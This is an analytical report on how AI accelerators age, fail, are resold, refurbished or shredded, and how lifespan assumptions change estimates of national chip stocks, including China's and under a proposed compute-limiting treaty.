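Using book value to estimate how many chips remain can produce a large error. If a state's companies bought 100,000 accelerators at the start of 2021 and depreciated them over five years, the chips would have no book value by the end of 2025. But if 1% failed permanently each year, about 95,000 would still work.

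## What happens to accelerators when their first owner is finished with them?

An owner who has finished with an accelerator can give it lighter work, sell it, return it to the maker, strip it for parts or shred it. Most of these routes leave records that only the companies involved can see.

| Route | Who handles the chip | Usual record | Does it stay in the country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter work | The same owner | Internal inventory | Yes, unless the owner moves it to a site abroad |
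| Direct sale | A smaller cloud company, business or university | Private contract and invoice | Depends on the buyer |
| Sale through a broker | A reseller or online marketplace | Listing and invoice, plus customs papers for a declared export | Depends on the final buyer |
| Return to the maker | The maker or its contractor | Warranty or take-back record | Depends on where the maker repairs or recycles |
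| Stripping for parts | A repair shop or recycler | Parts inventory, if anyone keeps one | The parts may go anywhere |
| Shredding | A recycler | Certificate of destruction | Only scrap remains |

### Lighter work under the same owner

A cloud company can move a chip from training to inference by changing the jobs its software sends it. The chip may not leave its rack, so the change doesn't appear in sales figures or customs data.

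Amazon's cloud business, AWS, appears to keep nearly all its A100s this way. Its chief executive, Matt Garman, said AWS had never retired an A100 server, "besides it going back, fail or something like that", as quoted by Fintool. Constellation Research's *AWS CEO Garman said space data centers likely to take longer* gives a broader exception, for servers that broke down or reached the end of their life. That version would make the claim almost meaningless, since a company could describe any retirement as the end of a server's life. Garman said customers still want A100s, partly because certain scientific calculations need the numerical precision that newer chips give up to run AI faster.

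Microsoft stopped renting out V100s in September 2025, according to *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026), a report by Barkr, a firm that values GPUs for lenders. This doesn't show where the chips went, and Microsoft could have kept some for its own work.

### Sale to a new owner

Universities, regional cloud companies and businesses that run smaller AI models all buy used A100s, according to Barkr. Hashrate Index, a trade publication, says the largest cloud companies regularly resell GPUs to recover some of their costs, and smaller ones buy them at a discount. These sales add nothing to NVIDIA's revenue, and they appear in trade data only if the chips cross a border.

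Brokers sell hardware for owners who have no buyer lined up. Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* reports that Core 4 Solutions listed a decommissioned 300-rack cluster for $59.7 million in October 2026. The cluster has 9,600 A100s, or about 3,000 H100-equivalents. Outsiders know about it only because the seller used a public website, and the listing doesn't show whether the cluster was sold.

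Specialised marketplaces are also appearing. Compute Exchange, which already matched customers with rented GPUs, opened one for used H100s and A100s in July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports that buyers had asked for anything from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs. Completed sales could be much lower, and several buyers may be asking for the same chips.

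### What used A100s and H100s cost

Published prices for a used A100 differ by a factor of more than seven. The eBay figure in the table is the asking price divided by the number of GPUs, although that price also includes the racks and 4,200 ordinary processors.

| Source | Date | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026) | April 2026 | $2,800–4,500 | – |
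| Barkr | April 2026 | $10,000–15,000 | $25,000–30,000 |
| Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware* | August 2026 | $9,490 | $25,860 |
| Laurent (2026), in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026*, refurbished | September 2026 | About $7,800 | – |
| Laurent, quoting a comment on Reddit | September 2026 | $2,000–4,000 | – |
| Tom's Hardware, eBay listing | October 2026 | About $6,200 | – |

Part of the spread in prices comes from comparing different products. NVIDIA sold the A100 with 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory, as a plug-in card or as a module for eight-GPU boards. Stoa's price is for the 80-gigabyte version, and both of Laurent's are for the 40-gigabyte version. Barkr finds that memory capacity predicts resale prices better than computing speed does. It also finds that complete eight-GPU servers sell about four times as fast as single cards, because someone buying a single card needs a suitable computer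 to put it in.

Laurent warns that these figures are mostly asking prices or sellers' indicative ranges. The sources also have a stake in the prices, because Standard Mobile Company deals in used hardware and Barkr's lending customers want their collateral to hold its value. Prices in China provide a rough check. James reports A100 servers selling there for up to $82,000 in June 2026. If those servers have eight GPUs, that is up to about $10,000 per GPU, in line with Barkr's range, though buyers in China have fewer alternatives.

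Estimates of volume are even weaker. Standard Mobile Company estimates that AI upgrades pushed $4.2 billion worth of GPUs onto the secondhand market in 2025–2026. That would be 930,000 to 1.5 million chips if all were A100s at the company's own prices, but 140,000 to 168,000 if all were H100s at Barkr's prices. A dollar total is therefore of little use for counting chips unless the mix of models is known.

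### Is the secondhand market too thin?

Critics of six-year accounting lives asked NVIDIA what happens to chips that the leading developers no longer want. A spokesperson answered that data centres redeploy them for inference, scientific computing and other work. Mihir Kshirsagar, who runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, examined that answer in *AI Chip Lifespans* in December 2025. He accepts that redeployment is sound in principle, but argues that it can justify six-year lives only if three conditions are met.

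Owners can resell their accelerators only if there are enough buyers. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue exceeded $115 billion a year, and Kshirsagar thinks the buyers of older chips have only a fraction of that to spend. Most businesses rent their computing from large cloud companies. A buyer also needs power, cooling and expertise, so the companies able to buy used H100s are largely the same ones that have H100s to sell.

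Second, each group of buyers has to absorb the old chips before the next wave arrives. Kshirsagar compares NVIDIA's roughly annual releases to Tesla's price cuts on new cars, after which used Teslas lost 25–30% of their value a year. A new GPU also lowers the value of older ones, even without a price cut, because it does more computing for the same money and electricity.

Finally, rents should be well above running costs. But in mid-December 2025 an H100 rented for $2.10 an hour and an A100 for $1.35, which Kshirsagar describes as operating costs plus a small margin.

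That description was doubtful even then. Zeoli puts running costs at about $0.40 an hour, so the H100 was earning roughly five times what it cost to run. Rents then rose. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that some customers renewed H100 contracts at the prices they had agreed two or three years earlier. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left. The firm helps arrange such rentals and sells data about them, but other price indexes also rose in 2026.

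Barkr disputes the use of rents as a test. Its index of used GPU prices follows the same models over time. The index rose from 100 in July 2024 to a record 118.2 in March 2026, although H100 rents had fallen 60–70% from their peak. The contrast is weaker than it looks because the index starts after used H100 prices had fallen from their late-2023 peak of over $40,000.

Comparing resale prices with book values tests the accounts more directly. An H100 bought for $30,000 in April 2023 and depreciated over six years had a book value of $15,000 in April 2026, when Barkr put its resale price at $25,000 or more. An A100 bought on the same day for $12,500 had a book value of $6,250. That is less than Barkr's resale price for an A100 but more than Standard Mobile Company's, so whether A100s were worth more than their book value depends on which price is more accurate.

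Kshirsagar's point about the number of buyers has not been properly tested yet. Standard Mobile Company's $4.2 billion over two years is under 2% of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue. The market could be that small because few companies want old chips, or because few owners are willing to sell them. Prices in 2026 support the second explanation, but owners were then selling only a small part of what they had. If the big cloud companies all replaced their H100s in the same year, prices could fall sharply.

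The dispute matters less for a national count than for investors. Kshirsagar himself expects old chips to sell, but at lower prices. Those prices make them affordable to owners who couldn't have bought them new, including some abroad.

### Refurbishment as a business

Resellers sell a "used" GPU as is, while a "refurbished" one has passed the seller's tests and may have a warranty. According to Hashrate Index, refurbished H100s sell for 15–25 percentage points more than used ones. If those are percentages of a $30,000 price when new, the difference is $4,500 to $7,500 a chip, which would easily cover testing and small repairs.

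Refurbishers first run diagnostics, then keep the GPU under heavy load for hours or days, because some faults appear only when the chip is hot. They can then repair the board and cooling, but a GPU with a failed memory stack usually sells only for parts.

The refurbisher may also adapt modules from eight-GPU servers for use in ordinary computers. The modules don't fit an ordinary computer's expansion slot, but traders sell adapter boards that provide the right connector and power supply. With a new heatsink and fan, the module then works much like a plug-in card. It usually loses the fast links to other GPUs, which run through the server's original board. The conversion makes chips from dismantled servers useful to people who want only one or two.

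China has an unusually independent repair trade because NVIDIA can't legally repair or replace restricted chips there. In other countries, the company usually replaces GPUs that fail under warranty, which normally lasts three years. A Reuters investigation carried by BNN Bloomberg, *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), found about a dozen small firms offering repairs, mostly of H100s and A100s that had reached China despite the export ban.

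One repair firm in Shenzhen had worked on gaming GPUs for 15 years before it took on AI chips in late 2024. It now repairs up to 500 AI chips a month, charging 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) for each, and has a test room with space for 256 servers where it can reproduce a customer's working conditions. A second firm says it can repair up to 200 a month, for about 10% of the chip's original price. Both firms' services include fixing fans and circuit boards, diagnosing memory faults and replacing broken parts. NVIDIA called using restricted products without its support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", but customers pay for hundreds of repairs a month, which suggests that they find it worthwhile.

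At full capacity, the two firms would repair 8,400 chips a year. That number is a poor guide to how many chips China has, because estimates of how often GPUs need repair differ widely. The firms' industry contacts told Reuters that a GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs a repair, which would mean 20 to 50 repairs a year for every 100 GPUs. At that rate, 17,000 to 42,000 GPUs would fill both firms' capacity. Meta's 32,000-GPU job had only 3.3 GPU faults a year for every 100 GPUs. At that rate, it would take about 250,000 GPUs if every fault needed a repair shop, and more if some didn't.

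The contacts' estimate is probably too high for a whole fleet, because repairers see only the chips that break. Even so, some chips in China may fail more often than Meta's after running around the clock for years without the maker's support. Reuters reports that failures are increasing but gives no measured rate.

### Mining cards and V100s

The largest earlier wave of secondhand GPUs came from cryptocurrency miners. Ethereum, the main currency mined with graphics cards, ended mining in September 2022, and miners sold their cards in bulk. Most were gaming cards with ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM.

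Buyers of used mining cards worried that years of non-stop work had worn them out. The likely effects are mixed. Miners often lowered the voltage to save electricity, which slows ageing, and a steady load avoids the repeated heating and cooling that strains solder joints. But mining also kept the memory hot and the fans running, which wears both. No large study seems to have measured how often ex-mining cards fail. Failure rates among resold cards would also be hard to interpret, because miners had already thrown out the cards that failed during mining.

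Counts of accelerators exclude gaming cards, but these cards can still do AI work, and James reports that Chinese buyers are now modifying them for this. A country short of accelerators can therefore gain some AI computing power that the count misses.

V100s are a closer precedent for the A100 and H100, since they are also data-centre chips with HBM. Small companies and hobbyists buy V100 modules from retired servers and run them on adapter boards. The modules are slow by current standards but can run smaller language models. Failure records for resold V100s seem to be missing too.

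The gap matters because chips that worked reliably for their first owner may not last long for the second. If 1% of chips fail permanently each year regardless of age, 96% of those resold at four years old will still work at eight. If lifespans instead follow the bell curve centred on nine years, only 75% will. Under either assumption, nearly all the chips would have worked for the first owner, so the buyer couldn't tell from the seller's experience which failure pattern to expect.

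### How Titan's GPUs ended in a shredder

Titan was still the twelfth most powerful supercomputer in the world when it shut down in 2019. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Big Iron Afterlife* (2020), Titan's maker, Cray, took it back under a recycling programme. Eight Cray employees spent 23 days moving 430,000 pounds of equipment out of the building, and 15 trucks carried it nearly 1,000 miles to a recycling plant in Dallas.

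Workers at the Regency Technologies plant took the cabinets apart by hand and sorted the pieces. They resold only the memory. Machines shredded the circuit boards, processors and GPUs, and refiners bought the gold and platinum. Cray kept some of the GPUs as spares for another of its machines.

The GPUs were shredded because their custom packaging made them hard to resell, and removing each one from its assembly would have cost more in labour than the GPU was worth. Nobody wanted the whole machine either, since it needed three cooling systems and several megawatts of electricity. A buyer who wanted only a few cabinets could get the same speed from a smaller, newer computer.

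Thousands of those GPUs had replaced cards with defective resistors and had been in use for little more than two or three years. An estimate of Titan's losses based on failure rates alone would have left out nearly all of this destruction.

Andree Jacobson of the New Mexico Consortium, a research organisation, told Route Fifty (2015) that retired government supercomputers were usually shredded to dust. The consortium's PRObE programme saved some of them for scientists and students, who would otherwise have had no access to such a system.

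Today's accelerators are worth more resold than scrapped. Even at Standard Mobile Company's prices, an A100 is worth thousands of dollars more than the metal in it, and the modules come in a standard format that other owners can use. An owner who shreds working A100s in 2026 gives up that resale value, so it probably has a reason other than the cost of dismantling them. Once resale prices drop below the cost of removal and testing, as they did for Titan's cards, shredding becomes cheaper again.

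### Do data-security rules require destroying the processor?

American data-security guidance generally doesn't require an owner to destroy an accelerator. The main document is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, which NIST, the American standards agency, revised in September 2025. Federal agencies must follow it, according to Data Destruction Inc., a disposal company, and several sets of rules for private companies refer to it. NIST defines sanitisation as making the data on a storage medium infeasible to access for a given level of effort. In its guide to the rules, which it has since updated, SK tes (2022) quotes NIST's explanation that the risk comes from the stored information.

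The guideline has three methods: clear, purge and destroy. Clearing and purging both remove the data and can leave the hardware fit for reuse, but purging protects against more determined attempts to recover the data. Destruction leaves the hardware unusable. Sensitive data usually calls for purging or destruction.

BitRaser, which sells data-erasure software, notes that the 2025 revision of the guideline counts working memory as a storage medium, so it covers an accelerator's HBM. But working memory loses its contents without power. According to BitRaser's *What is Media Sanitization as per NIST?*, the previous edition accepted removing the power as both clearing and purging working memory, a standard that an unpowered accelerator in a warehouse already meets.

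The rest of the server needs more attention. Dell's *Statement of Volatility* for one of its GPU servers separates parts that lose their data when the power goes off from parts that keep it. The parts that keep data include small chips that hold firmware and settings, and the drives that buyers add can hold customers' files. An accelerator board also has a small permanent memory, which normally stores firmware, a serial number and a record of faults. An owner can check or rewrite that memory without damaging the processor.

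Government laboratories also treat processors and storage differently. Oak Ridge removed more than 32,000 hard drives from the storage system of Summit, Titan's successor, to destroy them and recycle the metal (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, *Retiring and Shredding the Alpine Storage System*, 2024). The New Mexico Consortium could accept processors from old supercomputers, but never hard drives or flash memory that had held data.

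Owners can still set stricter rules. Military and intelligence agencies have their own requirements, and a company may shred whole servers because that costs less than paying staff to find every drive. A certificate of destruction that lists only "servers" or a weight of scrap doesn't give the number of accelerators destroyed. An owner's proof that it destroyed its drives doesn't establish that it also destroyed the accelerators.

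## How much do lifespan assumptions change an estimate of a national stock?

The effect of a lifespan assumption depends mostly on how fast the stock is growing. If a state doubles its stock every year, most of its chips are too young to have failed, and raising the assumed lifespan from three years to nine increases the estimate by only about a seventh. If the state acquired its last chips five years ago, the estimate is zero with a three-year lifespan and can include every chip it acquired with a nine-year lifespan.

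### What estimators assume now

Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of the computing power in NVIDIA's chips treats losses more explicitly than most. It scales up a database of large data centres, which covers about 20% of the total, to match NVIDIA's revenue. It then subtracts the GPUs expected to have failed, assuming that lifespans follow a bell curve centred on five years with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, so about two-thirds of chips fail between the ages of 3.5 and 6.5.

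Epoch AI based the five-year lifespan on the geometric mean, 5.1 years, of two figures, 2.9 years from the Titan supercomputer and nine years from Meta's Llama 3 training run. It estimated the resulting losses at about 7% of installed computing power, or up to 27% on pessimistic assumptions.

Epoch AI's total for the start of 2025, after subtracting losses, was about 3.9 million H100-equivalents. Assuming a mean lifespan of three years lowered this to about 3 million, and assuming nine years gave about 4 million, while the growth rate stayed at 2.3-fold a year. Other assumptions mattered at least as much. When Epoch AI varied how fast GPU prices fall, the total ranged from about 3 million to 5 million.

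The figures that Epoch AI publishes for each chip generation don't seem to include the deduction for age. Pascal, the generation before the V100, has the same computing power in every quarter from mid-2018 to the end of 2024, although the five-year curve would have removed about 90% of it by then. The generations also add up to 3.9 million H100-equivalents, the same as the total that should already exclude dead chips. The five-year curve removes about 3% of the computing power in the quarterly figures, and a three-year mean lifespan removes about 14%. Both are roughly half the losses that Epoch AI gives, so the headline total may be slightly too high.

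Epoch AI's 2026 data on chip sales leave out failures and retirements for simplicity. But they start in 2022, on the grounds that a chip typically lasts three to six years. This is a crude lifespan assumption, since it counts every chip sold before 2022 as gone and every later one as present. The 2025 estimate put the V100 and A100 generations at about 330,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2021, under 2% of the 20 million that the chipmakers in the sales data had sold by the end of 2025. Those generations still amounted to about 1.6 million chips, so leaving them out could matter in an estimate for a state that bought heavily before 2022.

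ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up chips that Chinese companies bought legally from 2020 onwards, smuggled in, made at home or rented abroad. The total is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. ChinaTalk says it hasn't deducted chips that burnt out. More than a third of the total is in foreign data centres, and failures among those chips belong in another country's count.

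Chinese official figures may count only servers shipped within a fixed number of years. *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)*, from the state think tank CAICT, gives a national total of 202 exaFLOPS (billions of billions of operations per second). Alongside that total, it reports shipments of 19.6 million ordinary servers and 500,000 AI servers over the past six years. If CAICT calculated the total from those shipments, it assumed that every server works for exactly six years. The 2021 edition, translated by the American research centre CSET, measures ordinary computing power from the "stock of servers".

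*Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025) projects the world's stock for the scenario "AI 2027". Its figures for 2025 start with 8.5 million H100-equivalents and add 11 million, but end with 18 million instead of 19.5 million. The 2024 and 2026 figures have similar gaps. If the gaps are losses, 13–18% of the previous year's stock is lost each year, far more than the evidence on permanent failures supports. Rounding is a more likely explanation, since there is no gap in 2027. The forecast also excludes chips much weaker than an A100, so it leaves out working V100s whatever their age.

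| Estimate | Result in H100-equivalents | Treatment of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, NVIDIA chips, start of 2025 | 3.9 million | Bell curve around five years |
| Epoch AI, chips sold by the end of 2025 | 20 million | None, but excludes sales before 2022 |
| ChinaTalk, China | 2.8 million | None |
| Dean, world, 2025 | 18 million | Small gaps, perhaps from rounding |

### How growth hides losses

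A short formula shows why most estimators can ignore lifespans and still be nearly right. Suppose that the total number of chips a state has ever acquired grows G-fold a year, and that every chip lasts exactly L years. The chips that have gone are the ones the state acquired more than L years ago. At that time the running total was 1/G^L of what it is now, so:

share of all chips ever acquired that is gone = 1 / G^L

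At 2.3-fold annual growth and a three-year life, the share is 1 ÷ (2.3 × 2.3 × 2.3), or 8%. The table gives the share for other combinations.

| Growth per year | Chips last three years | Six years | Nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4% | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 2.3-fold | 8% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 1.74-fold | 19% | 4% | 0.7% |
| 1.43-fold | 34% | 12% | 4% |
| 1.2-fold | 58% | 33% | 19% |

The top row shows the world's growth in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The 1.74 and 1.43 are for China. In a Chinese news report, Gu relays figures from the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur, which put growth in the country's AI computing power at 74% in 2024 and forecast 43% for 2025. A lasting slowdown from 74% to 43% would roughly triple the share of chips lost at a six-year life.

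If chip purchases grow 2.3-fold a year, assuming a service life of six years instead of three makes the estimated stock only 8% larger. If they grow 1.2-fold a year, it makes the estimate 58% larger. A lifespan assumption that has little effect on a world estimate can therefore badly distort an estimate for a country whose purchases have levelled off.

The effect of a lifespan assumption also depends on whether the stock is measured in computing power or chips, because computing power grows faster than the number of chips. Dean splits computing power's growth of about 2.25-fold a year into 1.65-fold growth in the amount of silicon and 1.35-fold growth in its efficiency. With a three-year life, 9% of all the computing power ever acquired would be out of service, compared with 22% of the silicon.

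The formula assumes steady growth over at least the life of a chip. After a sudden jump in purchases, the stock is younger than the formula implies and has lost less. After a sudden drop, the stock is older than the formula implies, and the formula soon becomes useless.

### Failure rates read as ages at death

Both numbers behind Epoch AI's five-year lifespan are failure rates. Treating Meta's nine-year figure as the average age at which chips fail, instead of as a loss of about 11% a year, puts nearly all failures after age six. Few chips in a fast-growing stock are that old, so estimated losses fall almost to zero.

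The size of the effect follows from a second formula, for chips that fail at a constant rate r. Each year, the number of dead chips rises by r times the number alive. In a stock that has grown steadily for a long time, the dead must also multiply as fast as everything else, at a yearly rate of ln G, the natural logarithm of the growth factor. The two have to match, so r × alive = ln G × dead, which gives:

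share of all chips ever acquired that is gone = r / (r + ln G)

With 2.3-fold annual growth, ln G is 0.83. If 11% of chips fail permanently each year, the dead share of all chips acquired is 0.11 ÷ (0.83 + 0.11), or 12%. If lifespans instead follow the bell curve centred on nine years, the share is 0.1%. For every million chips acquired, these two readings of Meta's figure give about 120,000 and 1,200 dead chips, respectively.

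| Assumption | Share gone at 2.3-fold growth | Share gone at 1.2-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% fail each year | 1.2% | 5% |
| 3% fail each year | 3.5% | 14% |
| 11% fail each year | 12% | 38% |
| Bell curve around five years | 3.4% | 42% |
| Bell curve around nine years | 0.1% | 20% |

Epoch AI's default works reasonably well for the fast-growing stock it was estimating. Evidence from large clusters supports a permanent loss of 0.3% to 3% a year, and at 2.3-fold growth the five-year bell curve removes about as many chips as a 3% annual loss would. Two errors roughly cancel out, because treating a failure rate as a lifespan delays the losses and counting every failure as permanent exaggerates them.

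The errors stop cancelling when growth slows. At 1.2-fold growth, the same five-year curve removes 42% of all chips ever acquired, three times as many as a 3% rate does. An analyst who used that curve for a state with slow growth would probably count many working chips as retired, unless the state's chips do wear out at around five years. Nobody has shown that this happens to accelerators without a manufacturing defect.

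### What losses would do to an estimate for China

According to ChinaTalk's figures, China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents of computing power on its own territory, nearly all of it recent. The main legal import, NVIDIA's H20, was on sale from early 2024 to April 2025, most of the smuggled chips arrived in 2024 and 2025, and the data on Huawei's current chips start in 2024. If imports arrived evenly over each period and Chinese-made chips averaged one year old, the average age weighted by computing power was a little over a year at the end of 2025.

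A stock that young has had little time to fail.

| Assumption | H100-equivalents lost by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| 1% fail each year | About 20,000 |
| 3% fail each year | About 70,000 |
| 11% fail each year | About 230,000 |
| Bell curve around five years | About 30,000 |

The uncertainty about how many chips arrived is much larger. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is so wide mainly because Epoch AI thinks the share of smuggling that has been discovered could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. Even the pessimistic 11% failure rate changes the Chinese total by less than a fifth of the width of that range. For now, studying shipments would improve the estimate more than studying failures.

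A companion article by ChinaTalk estimates how much computing power China needs for the AI work it does, and also arrives at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. This demand-side estimate leaves out dead chips, because they do no work. If losses were very large, the supply-side count of chips acquired should be well above it. The two estimates are close, but the supply-side range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million is too wide to confirm that losses are small.

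Chip losses will affect estimates of China's stock more if its purchases slow down. The A100s and similar chips it bought before late 2022 make up only about 3% of the computing power on its territory, so whether they still work barely changes the total. By 2030 the chips it acquired in 2024 and 2025 will be five or six years old, and they will make up a larger share of the stock if China has added fewer chips since.

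### A million chips and no new supply

Lifespans matter most if production stops or other countries cut off a state's imports. The table starts with one million chips, all new on the day supply ends.

| Assumption | Left after five years | Left after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% fail each year | 951,000 | 904,000 |
| 4% fail each year | 815,000 | 665,000 |
| 9% fail each year | 624,000 | 389,000 |
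| Bell curve around five years | 500,000 | About 400 |
| Bell curve around nine years | 996,000 | 252,000 |

A rate of 4% is slightly above the range that cluster data support, but it is reasonable for a state that can no longer send chips back to their maker. The 9% rate is probably too high for chips in their first years, because it is based on counting every faulty GPU and every memory fault in Meta's Llama 3 run as fatal.

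The ten-year figures for constant rates are probably too high, because they leave out wear-out, which could begin within that time. If the loss were 4% a year for five years and 15% a year after that, about 360,000 chips would remain after ten years instead of 665,000.

Few real stocks would consist only of new chips when supply ended. If a country's acquisitions had been growing 2.3-fold a year, its average chip would be just over a year old, but with 1.2-fold growth it would be about five and a half years old. Chips in the country with slower growth would wear out years earlier, even if both countries had the same chips and maintained them equally well.

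Owners could slow the decline by repairing some failed chips with parts from others. Suppose 9% of chips fail each year, and a third of those have a fault in a replaceable part, such as a power regulator. The other two-thirds have dead logic or memory but can supply the parts. These repairs would cut the annual loss to 6%, leaving 734,000 of an initial million chips after five years instead of 624,000. A stockpile of new parts would have the same effect without the need to strip dead chips. Stripping a working chip increases the number in service only if its parts can be used to repair at least two others.

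Lighter use would also help chips last longer. Running a chip ten degrees cooler roughly halves many kinds of heat damage. If such damage causes half of a 4% annual loss, running chips cooler would cut the loss to 3% and leave 859,000 chips after five years instead of 815,000. But if owners cool the chips by slowing them down, they get less computing from each one in the meantime.

Spare accelerators are already part of the stock, so installing them keeps data centres full without adding to it. A state that runs 900,000 chips and keeps 100,000 unpowered could replace every failure for almost three years at a 4% annual loss rate, or for a little over a year at 9%. An outsider who watched only the data centres would see no decline during that time, even though the stock was shrinking.

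### Chips counted twice or not at all

An analyst who uses the right failure rate can still miscount the stock, most easily by overlooking warranty replacements. Suppose a state buys a million chips with a three-year warranty, 3% become faulty each year, and the maker replaces every faulty chip. After three years the state still has a million chips, but an analyst who starts from sales and subtracts 3% a year will report 913,000.

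By contrast, an analyst who counts dies or memory stacks at the factory has to subtract the failed chips. Unless the maker could repair the returned chips, it had to produce about 90,000 extra as replacements, and production data include them. Without the subtraction, the estimate would be about 90,000 too high.

The full deduction applies to smuggled chips under either method, because NVIDIA won't replace them. An estimate for China could therefore use a higher loss rate for smuggled chips than for Huawei chips, which Huawei can replace.

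A count built up from data centres can include resold chips twice. If a cloud company sells 10,000 A100s and the buyer opens a new cluster with them, an analyst who doesn't know the first cluster has closed will count 20,000. Epoch AI argues that this can't matter much for NVIDIA's chips as a whole. If the average GPU changes hands after three years, second-hand chips should make up less than a twelfth of the total, because the stock has grown twelvefold since the first owners bought them. This limit is again 1/G^L, so it also depends on growth. If the stock grew only 1.2-fold a year, the limit would be 58%, which is too high to rule out a large overcount.

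A count of data centres can also leave out chips that still exist. When an owner upgrades a data centre, Epoch AI removes the old GPUs from its total. Its figure for the V100's generation fell by about a quarter, equivalent to roughly 200,000 V100s, between late 2022 and autumn 2023, then stayed flat until the end of 2024. The drop more likely came from upgrades than from ageing, which would have kept lowering the figure. Owners may have stored or sold many of the removed chips.

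Exports of used chips don't affect the world total, but they make national estimates wrong, because sales data usually assign a chip to its first buyer. If American companies sold 100,000 old A100s to buyers in another country, an estimate based on original sales would count 100,000 too many chips in the United States and 100,000 too few in the other country. This error, equal to 32,000 H100-equivalents, would be trivial for the United States. If the other country were China, it would equal about half of the A100s that Chinese companies bought legally before the export controls of October 2022.

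Any estimate that uses a service life or an accounting life in place of a physical life omits stored chips, even though their owner could switch them on again whenever it had power and servers for them.

### Low attrition for finding chips, higher for using them

The right assumption depends on which mistake would do more harm. An inspector who wants to know whether a state is hiding chips should assume that few have failed. Suppose the state acquired a million new chips five years ago and none since, and now declares 700,000. An inspector who assumes a 9% annual loss expects 624,000 and sees no sign of hidden chips. One who assumes 1% expects 951,000 and asks the state to account for the missing 251,000.

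If the true rate is 1% a year, the first inspector's assumption would let the state hide 327,000 working chips by declaring 624,000. Assuming low attrition prevents this but raises more false alarms. An honest state that really lost 4% a year would have 815,000 chips left, and an inspector who assumed 1% would ask it to account for 136,000 that no longer work. The state could produce repair records and the failed chips, though a dishonest state could invent losses. A shortfall found by assuming a low rate should therefore prompt questions, not count as proof of cheating.

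Assuming a low loss rate would overstate how much computing a state can actually do, because the estimate would include dead chips. For a comparison between countries, the analyst should use the most likely loss rate. A government planning how long its own chips will last should use a higher one, since running short would do more harm than having some left over. A military analyst who fears underestimating a rival may still prefer a low rate, but should present the result as a worst case.

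Usable computing power also excludes working chips that aren't running, which far outnumber failed ones in a fast-growing stock. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million were running if installation takes three months after a sale, and about 12 million if it takes six. By the same reasoning, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts 69% of Google's accelerators and 74% of Meta's as running then. At the world's recent threefold growth, a permanent failure rate of 1% a year would account for less than 1% of all chips sold.

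After supply ends, owners install the last deliveries within a few months. From then on, failures, repairs and storage explain the gap between chips acquired and chips running. If 815,000 of a million chips survive five years, and 5% of the survivors are in repair and 10% in storage, about 693,000 are running. An inspector should look for all 815,000, including those in repair and storage.

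## Could retired chips return to service unnoticed?

A state could almost certainly return a few hundred retired accelerators to use without outsiders noticing. Returning 100,000 would be much harder if an agreement tracked chips after they left service. Most proposals for such agreements concentrate on how chips enter data centres and include little or nothing about how they leave.

A chip that has dropped out of a count can return in three ways.

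| What the owner reported | What really happened | What an inspector needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is retired | It still worked and went into storage or to a new owner | Where it is now |
| The chip is broken | It was broken, but someone later repaired it | Whether it still doesn't work |
| The chip is broken | It worked all along | Whether it ever failed |

It is normal to store or sell a retired chip that still works. If a count excludes retired chips, a state can hold more working chips than the count includes, even if no one lied.

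A state can also honestly report a chip as broken, only for the chip to be repaired later. Suppose a state loses 40,000 chips a year to faults that its own technicians can't fix, and a third of those faults are in replaceable parts. If a capable repair trade then develops, as one has in China, about 13,000 of each year's failed chips could return to service.

Reporting a working chip as broken is deception, and it is expensive. An A100 that rents for $1.02 an hour and costs $0.40 an hour to run earns about $3,800 a year after running costs if customers rent it 70% of the time. Keeping 100,000 of them idle would cost their owner about $380 million a year. A company would seldom do that for its own benefit, but a government might pay it to do so.

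### What 100,000 old A100s could do

A group of 100,000 A100s has the same computing speed as about 32,000 H100s. At full load, the A100 chips alone draw about 40 megawatts, compared with 22 megawatts for the H100 chips.

A stock of 100,000 retired A100s would be enough to break a strict limit on AI training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. In its examples, chips run at half their maximum speed. At that rate, 100,000 A100s working together would reach the limit in about 18 hours. In three days, they could match the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that used about four times the limit. A run a thousand times the limit would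 take two years, so the same chips would be poorly suited to competing with the largest developers.

The chips would also need a data centre. The rack counts in the table are based on 32 A100s per rack, as in the used cluster that a broker listed on eBay in 2026.

| Need | For 100,000 A100s | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 12,500 servers of eight chips, in about 3,100 racks | Purchases of new servers, but not old ones that the owner kept |
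| Electricity | 40 megawatts for the chips, and more for everything else | Power lines, substations and electricity use |
| Cooling | Equipment to remove all that heat | Cooling plant outside the building, and heat on thermal images |
| Networking | Fast links between the servers | Large orders of switches and cables |
| Spares | About 1,000 chips a year at a 1% loss rate | Very little, if the owner already has them |
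| Software | A version that supports the A100 | Almost nothing |

Electricity and cooling are the hardest to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents. The chips at a site of that size would need about 13 megawatts if they were A100s, but only 7 if they were H100s, so old chips are easier to detect for the same computing power.

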